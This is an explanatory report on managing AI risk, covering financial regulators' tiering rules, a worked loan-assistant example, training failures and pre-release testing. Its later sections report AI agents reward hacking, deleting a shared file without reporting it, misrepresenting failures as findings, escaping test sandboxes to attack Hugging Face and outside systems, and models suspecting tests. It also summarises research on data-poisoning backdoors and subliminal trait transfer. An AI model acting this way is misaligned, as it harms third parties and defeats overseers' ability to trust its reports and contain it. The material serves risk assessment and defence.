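MAS chose to cover generative AI from the start. Its final guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). These include AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on life cycle controls. MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

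The draft MAS put out for consultation in November 2025 required institutions to judge each use of AI on at least its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. In Waystone's summary, impact means the effect on customers, operations and compliance, while complexity includes how opaque the model is and any problems with its data. Reliance is how far critical decisions and customer outcomes depend on the AI. The final wording may differ, but Tan reports that respondents strongly supported an approach proportionate to risk.

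Impact in MAS's draft resembles materiality in SR 26-2, and complexity resembles inherent risk. The American agencies treat reliance as part of exposure, whereas MAS's draft requires institutions to consider it separately. Considering reliance separately is useful when two banks buy the same credit score. One bank automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, while the other gives the score to a loan officer who also reads the applicant's file. A wrong score does more damage at the first bank, even if both lend the same amount.

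According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the draft also had institutions rate each use before and after applying controls. Keeping both ratings prevents a dangerous use from looking harmless because its controls are working. If a control fails, staff can look up how much it had reduced the risk.

The Reserve Bank of India issued its own principles on 3 December 2026. They cover many kinds of lender, from foreign banks to regional rural banks, and call for a board-approved framework and independent validation of models from outside providers (EconoTimes, *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, 2026). The June draft would have required lenders to review every model's risk tier at least once a year and to be able to shut down any AI model immediately (Business Today, *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

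A fixed yearly review prevents a bank from rating a model once and never reassessing it. SR 26-2 sets no such interval and lets the timing of validation vary with the model. A yearly review can be too slow for an AI agent, because an engineer can change its permissions in an afternoon. The OCC suggests that banks reassess a use whenever it changes materially, which would catch such a change sooner if somebody reports it.

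### Frameworks for everyone else

Bank examiners don't supervise hospitals or software firms, but these organisations can use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which has four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities, policies and how much risk the organisation will accept. "Map" covers what a system is for and whom it could affect, which for the bank might include the brother who guaranteed a customer's loan. "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, for instance by counting wrong answers about repayment charges. "Manage" is deciding what to do about the results, including whether to switch the system off. NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk, so two hospitals could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

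An independent auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The organisation has to assess its AI risks and the possible effects on people, choose controls and justify any that it leaves out, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. For the bank, a certificate would be some evidence that the software firm takes these tasks seriously. But the auditor examines how the firm manages AI and does not certify the accuracy of each product, so a certified firm could still launch the assistant with the one-sentence limit that hid the charge.

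NIST and ISO wrote for organisations of every kind, while the 2025 profile by Barrett and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's four functions to general-purpose models. These models are particularly hard for their developers to rank because, unlike a bank checking what depends on the loan assistant, a developer cannot list everything that its customers will build. Barrett and colleagues therefore direct developers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and to set limits in advance on the risks they will accept. They also want developers to keep track of serious risks that nobody can yet measure. This is sensible because ranking only measured risks would put a new and poorly understood danger at the bottom.

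### Ranking the loan assistant

Suppose the bank scores each use of AI from 1 to 3 on each of the criteria in MAS's draft: impact, complexity and reliance. A total of 3 or 4 puts the use in the low tier, 5 to 7 in the medium tier, and 8 or 9 in the high tier. Any use that scores 3 for impact goes in the high tier, whatever its total. These scores and cut-offs are invented, and a real bank would have to justify its own.

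| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Low |
| Loan assistant, advice only | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Medium |
| Payment program with fixed rules | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | High, because of impact |
| Loan assistant that may approve loans | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | High |

The spam filter learned from millions of emails, and nobody can list its rules, so it scores 2 for complexity. But it only moves suspicious messages to a folder that staff check every day. In a typical failure, someone reads a customer's complaint a day late. The bank can give the filter an owner, count how many genuine messages it wrongly moves each month and otherwise leave it alone.

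A wrong answer from the assistant about early repayment could cost customers a total of 30,000 euros a month, but the bank can refund them. Customers act on the assistant's answers without staff checking them, though no loan depends on its approval. The medium tier might require independent validation before launch and regular checks of a sample of conversations.

The payment program shows why the bank needs its exception. It pays suppliers automatically by following a short list of rules, and an error could send a large sum to the wrong account. Because the program is simple, its total is only 7, the same as the assistant's. Without the exception, the low complexity score would partly offset the danger in the total, even though simple software can lose as much money as complicated software.

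Now suppose the bank lets the assistant approve loans. The model's parameters don't change, so its complexity score stays at 3. Its impact and reliance scores both rise to 3, because the bank now lends money on the assistant's decision. If it approves 500 loans a month, averaging 15,000 euros, and 2% go to people who cannot afford them, the bank lends 150,000 euros a month to ten borrowers who may end up in serious debt that a refund cannot put right. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect, because the bank will eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The change would probably also make the assistant high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

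The bank could have a loan officer confirm every approval. That might lower the reliance score to 2 after controls, but the total would still be 8. Even this small reduction depends on how carefully the officer reviews each approval. Spending two minutes on each of the 500 approvals would take her nearly 17 hours a month. If the bank gives her only three hours, she will have about 20 seconds for each. The bank should score the assistant again before letting it approve loans, because the inventory still describes it as a medium-risk chatbot that only gives advice.

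## How does training produce unwanted behaviour, and how is it caught?

The bank decides how much power to give its loan assistant, but it had no part in training the model behind it. Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, such as agreeing with customers who are wrong. The developer has the best chance of catching this behaviour early, because it can see the training data and compare versions of the model during training.

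### From predicting text to earning rewards

In pre-training, the model predicts each next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the piece that actually came next slightly more likely. This improves the model's predictions whether or not the text is true. If a thousand forum posts repeat the same mistake about early repayment, the model gets better at predicting forum posts by learning the mistake.

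Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt and several reward signals rate its responses. The algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals can cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts.

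A developer can't directly measure how helpful an answer is, so it may reward something it can count, such as how often users click a thumbs-up button. Helpful answers usually earn more clicks, but when a less helpful answer would earn more, training favours that answer. Specialists call this reward misspecification, meaning that the reward omits or distorts part of what the developer wants. One result is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers.

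Suppose a customer tells the loan assistant that she wants to borrow 15,000 euros to invest in a friend's restaurant. One possible reply warns her that she will owe the money even if the restaurant closes. Another praises her loyalty and explains how to apply. In this invented example, a careful rater prefers the warning and customers prefer the praise:

| Reply | Rater's score | Customers' approval | Total if the rater counts for 70% | Total if the rater counts for 50% |
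|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns her | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Praises her | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

When the rater's approval counts for 70% of the total, training makes the warning more likely. When it counts for 50%, training makes the praise more likely, although the rater and the customers have the same preferences as before. This change happens once customers' approval counts for more than about 43% of the total.

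### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI thinks a shift of this kind contributed to its best-known training failure. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

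Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, including some about its behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in these trials.

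The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others worried more about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the model because of the encouraging numbers and positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

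OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this for every ChatGPT user because it controlled the computers that ran the model.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations for small updates as well as large ones. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

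OpenAI wrote both accounts within about a week of the rollback and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

### A few poisoned documents

At OpenAI, the harm came from a reward the company had chosen itself. Outsiders can also influence training through data poisoning, which means planting text where a developer is likely to collect it. One aim of data poisoning is to create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

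Developers once had some reason to think that large models were safer from data poisoning, because a few bad documents would be lost among billions of good ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The larger models also trained on more clean text, as they would in practice. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure and does little harm.

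Attacks with 250 documents succeeded at every model size, while attacks with 100 failed. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50, and by the end of training it had risen by more than 200 at all sizes. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models, which were trained on the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest.

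Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem.

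Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to catch the poisoned documents. If every document in the largest training set were about as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain roughly 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

The study does not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model in this way. Its backdoors were simple, and planting more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Today's leading models can also be far larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 to them is a guess. But the results are a good reason not to rely on the quantity of training data as a defence.

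### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers also train models on text that other models have produced, partly because it is cheap. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that one model (the "teacher") can pass a trait to another (the "student") through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud's team instructed a teacher to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. In a similar test, a teacher passed on broadly harmful behaviour.

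Gisler and colleagues tried the same with ordinary sentences. They instructed a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words linked to the animal. A student copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher instructed to love dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

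*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a student model can acquire a teacher model's liking for owls from number sequences. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activations, the values it computes while processing text, in a roughly constant direction. That shift makes it more likely to mention owls in a conversation about animals, and also slightly changes which numbers it picks in a sequence. A student that learns to copy those number choices acquires a similar shift, and with it the liking for owls. Removing the shift from the teacher while it generated the data eliminated nearly all of the effect. A filter that looks for owls cannot find this signal, because it lies in the pattern of number choices.

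Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. The transfer vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one set-up, a student model mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed that prompt.

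Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then did get transfer while training all the parameters, though in a model with only 160 million. They also found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any of the comparison students, and the median gain among that 97% was 35 percentage points. Between two different model families, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The risk therefore looks greatest when a developer trains a new version of a model on the output of an older one.

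Traits can also survive several rounds of this. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each model trained only on numbers from the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the original teachers to 56% after one round and 21% after ten. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the owl direction. A developer that tested them only without that prompt would wrongly conclude that the trait was gone. The researchers had picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

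Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and sycophancy may not transfer as easily. But if a developer used an older, flattering model to write 10,000 training conversations about loans, the new model might still become more flattering, even if reviewers confirmed every fact and removed every compliment. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that generated it, may work better than inspecting the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance on the task.

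### What filtering removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is more promising when the unwanted material is easy to recognise. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It planned to publish the model's parameters and did not want a freely available model to extend what AI can do in hacking.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily as post-training expanded. Moonshot traced the increase to security content in a general dataset and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed such data from both stages but kept ordinary programming tasks.

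Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over Kimi K3.

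One likely reason is that attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. A model that can follow a program closely enough to repair a memory error has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Removing more programming data might have cut the hacking score further, but it would also have made the model worse at the work most customers want.

An outside test gives some idea of what remained. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi with Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. On one simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not have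 to get round any safeguards.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model completed the hardest one. The institute compared Kimi with a rival rather than with Moonshot's unfiltered version, so its results do not measure how much the filter helped. But they show that a model can still be a capable attacker after its developer has removed hacking data.

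### Checks during training

Since filters miss things, a developer also needs records of where its data came from (data provenance). For each dataset, the developer can record the source, the collection date and any model that generated or selected the text. Selection matters because, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains, researchers have also used a biased model to choose among existing examples instead of writing new ones. If the developer later discovers that an older model was sycophantic, it can find the datasets that model generated or selected and retrain without them. Provenance is less useful for pages from the open web, because recording a page's address does not show who changed the text or why.

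The developer can review the reward before training starts. Reviewers might write several deliberately bad answers and calculate the reward each would get, as in the restaurant example. If praise scores higher than the warning, they can change the weights of the reward signals before the model learns from them. They should score the answers using all the signals together, because OpenAI's changes had each looked fine separately.

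During training, the developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals and test them. Suppose it saves one every day of a two-week run and gives each copy 500 prompts in which a customer says something false about a loan. The day 3 copy corrects 460 of the customers, but the day 9 copy corrects only 350, while the reward keeps rising. This suggests that the model is learning to please people rather than to be accurate. The developer can stop the run, return to an earlier copy and change the reward. The 500 prompts must stay out of training, or the model may learn to pass the test and flatter customers everywhere else.

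Engineers can also monitor the run continuously by reading samples of the model's answers and setting alarms for sudden changes in the scores. They can sometimes monitor the model's internals too. Blank and colleagues saw the student's internal shift grow steadily during its first 1,000 training steps, but they already knew which direction to measure. Detection is much harder when a developer doesn't know which trait to look for or what triggers a backdoor.

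### The decision to release

These checks work only if someone can act on a bad result. OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but the company launched it anyway. Developers need reviewers who can provide the "effective challenge" that US regulators recommend to banks, and who have enough standing to delay a launch.

Settling the conditions for release before the results arrive also helps. A team that has agreed to hold back any model that corrects fewer than 85% of false statements cannot easily talk itself into accepting 70% because early users seem happy. A fixed threshold won't cover an unexpected problem, so reviewers also need the power to stop a launch over a doubt they cannot yet measure.

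According to Maier, Moonshot justified publishing the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by saying that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is relative, so the hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable can rise whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Moonshot also cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded since November.

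## What can tests before release show?

A developer may hold back any model that corrects fewer than 85% of customers' false statements, but the result depends on which statements the developer tests. A model that passes on 500 invented prompts could do worse with the bank's customers, who have different loans and describe them in their own words.

### Four kinds of test

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which testers use to find out what a model can do. A single overall score can hide weaknesses in specific areas. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a combined index from the research group Epoch AI but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight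 benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed and could not find enough information about the other four.

Some models get high scores by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included looking up published solutions. Strict instructions against cheating reduced its frequency from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests.

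In red-teaming, testers attack a model to learn how easily someone can provoke harmful behaviour. The security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models in November 2026, and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at the 0.3% rate, a persistent attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

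A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker lacked skill or time. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and only 1,179 of the participants succeeded. A company that had picked five of these people at random as its testers would have had about a 22% chance of picking none who succeeded.

Validation shows whether a system suits one intended use. For the loan assistant, independent reviewers would test the whole product with the bank's real documents and compare each answer with the customer's contract. They would have a good chance of finding last year's product sheet. But an assistant that passes may still be bad at deciding who should get a loan, because the reviewers tested only whether it explains loans accurately.

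Trials with real users show what happens when people ask questions that no tester thought of. Trials can mislead if the organisation measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when trial users seemed to like its flattering version of GPT-4o. The bank should therefore check whether the answers in a trial were correct, as well as whether customers liked them. Trials also tend to be small. A mistake that occurs once in a thousand conversations has about a 74% chance of never appearing in a trial of 300.

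### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the firm asks the assistant 1,000 questions and every answer is correct. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the firm may have been lucky.

If the assistant fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, *n* tests would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

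If 1,000 tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 600 failures in the assistant's 200,000 conversations a month. That many tests would have missed the one-in-a-thousand mistake about early repayment roughly 37% of the time.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
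| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Large tests take a lot of work because someone has to judge the answers. At two minutes each, 30,000 answers would take 1,000 hours. If the firm finds one failure in 1,000 tests, the bound rises to about 0.47%, or roughly 950 failures a month. The firm can correct the fault and test again, but it needs new questions, because repeating the old ones would mainly show that it had fixed the known fault.

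The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the firm wrote 50 questions and had a model rephrase each one 20 times. If the assistant always gets all 20 versions of a question right or all 20 wrong, the firm has in effect run only 50 tests. The bound is then 6%, or 12,000 failures a month.

It also assumes that the test questions resemble a random sample of real ones. Suppose all 1,000 questions concern standard loans, but a tenth of real conversations are about fixed-rate loans, and the assistant gets 5% of those wrong. That is 1,000 failures a month, well above the supposed limit of 600, and asking more questions about standard loans would not reveal them. Before launch, the firm could take questions from customers' past letters and calls to the bank, if data protection law allows this. These questions may still differ from what people type into a chat window.

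### The same model in another setting

An AI agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the check on its work without properly doing the job. Gray Swan's new measurements of this behaviour show how much a result can depend on the model and the situation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

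The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In the results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the three lowest-scoring models is uncertain, but all three clearly cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

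An average cheating rate of 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25. The second model would be a bad choice for a company whose work resembles that scenario. Buyers therefore need the results for each scenario, which Gray Swan publishes. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

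A good score for cheating may not carry over to other hazards. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A good score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in ordinary work, because 25 scenarios cannot represent everything that people ask an agent to do. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about reward hacking and says the model often does more than they asked. This is one commentator's judgement, partly based on other users' reports, and it includes no rate to compare with Gray Swan's 0.8%.

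Testing an agent alone does not show how it will behave when deployed with others, because its teammates' actions can influence it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the cheat they saw had been accepted. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, even with no record of teammates' submissions, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

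Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

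Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so someone choosing between them by that index would have missed the difference. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and a law firm might find a different gap or none.

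Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of real projects in July 2026. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released, so such results can go out of date quickly.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a firm that saves money by having a model mark its tests risks missing failures. If the marker catches only 80% of the loan assistant's wrong answers, 1,000 tests with no detected failure could still mean a failure rate of 0.375%, or about 750 failures a month.

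### Models that suspect a test

A model can sometimes work out that it is in a test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark, then found the answers online and decoded them. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

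The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published in December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

The figure does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, that it changed its behaviour, or that it would behave worse elsewhere. A model might also suspect a test during real work. If it did so just as often there, its suspicions would not make the test differ from ordinary use.

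When a model often suspects that it is being tested, testers have little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't. If a model has no failures in 1,000 test cases but considers in 960 of them that it might be in a test, only 40 cases remain. Those 40 alone give an upper bound of 7.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% for the full 1,000.

Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running each case in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one copied as closely as possible from real work. If the model cheats in 1% of the obvious tests and 6% of the realistic ones, the lower figure is a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment. If the rates match, the testers have some reassurance, though the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

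For the loan assistant, test awareness is a smaller worry than an outdated product sheet. A model that copies a wrong figure from the sheet will do so whether or not it detects a test. Test awareness matters more for cheating and deception, where a model may be able to do the job properly but sometimes does not.

### Tests that caused harm

A model that mistakes the real world for a test can be more dangerous than one that makes the opposite mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

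Anthropic blamed both the faulty connection and the models. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during other tests, run by AISI. One agent faked identities to plant malware, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

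In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test, which was reward hacking on a large scale. *Your AIs don't do what you want* explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure their full ability. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment used to fetch program packages, then reached the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database.

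Before a test like Anthropic's, an engineer could try to reach the internet from inside the environment, with the same permissions as the agent. That check might well have exposed the wrong connection, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because nobody knew about the flaw they used. A safer design has no route to the outside, with every program the agent needs copied in beforehand. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. Testers also need an alarm for unexpected traffic and someone on duty who can shut the test down, particularly when they have weakened a model's safeguards.

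Strict isolation leaves an agent without internet access, which is unusual and may make it more likely to suspect a test. Testers can make the closed environment more realistic by building imitation websites and companies inside it. This takes work and will never copy the internet perfectly, but giving the agent real internet access would expose outsiders to the risks of the experiment.

### What a release decision can rest on

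Deciding whether to release a model starts with stating its intended use, because otherwise nobody can tell which test cases are representative. For the loan assistant, this might be "answers general questions about the bank's standard loans, in writing, for existing customers". The firm also needs to consider how people might misuse or misunderstand the assistant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

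The bank and the firm then need to agree on a tolerable failure rate before they see any results. Suppose they accept at most one wrong answer about charges per 1,000 conversations. To show this with 95% confidence, the firm needs about 3,000 test conversations with no wrong answers about charges, using questions like those customers ask. If it can run only 1,000, even a perfect result will not be enough.

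They also have to count every attempt. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If the firm tests ten versions with only trivial differences, using new questions each time, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. Reporting only that run would make the assistant look more reliable than it is. A buyer who runs its own tests, or an independent auditor, should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

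Where it has little evidence, the bank can limit the assistant's use. If few test questions concerned fixed-rate loans, the assistant can pass questions about them to staff. The bank could also start with 10,000 conversations a month. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound would correspond to 30 failures a month instead of 600. The bank could refund those at 150 euros each, or 4,500 euros in total. It can widen access as it checks more real conversations.

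Some failures are so serious that no test of practical size could show they are rare enough. Ziosi and colleagues cite a safety goal from established risk management: no single failure shall cause loss of life. If a hospital wants a model to help with doses, the model could pass 30,000 tests without an error and still get one answer in 10,000 wrong. The hospital would need a pharmacist or a separate program to check the model's doses before they reach patients, and it would have to test that safeguard with wrong doses to see how many get through.

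## What do model cards tell the next user?

The firm that built the loan assistant and the developer of the model inside it both have test results. The bank can use these results only if someone writes them down and explains what the tests covered. This information usually goes in a model card, a document that comes with a model and describes its intended use, test results and limits. Nearly every popular open-weight model now has a card, but many cards leave out what a buyer most needs to know.

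### The original nine sections

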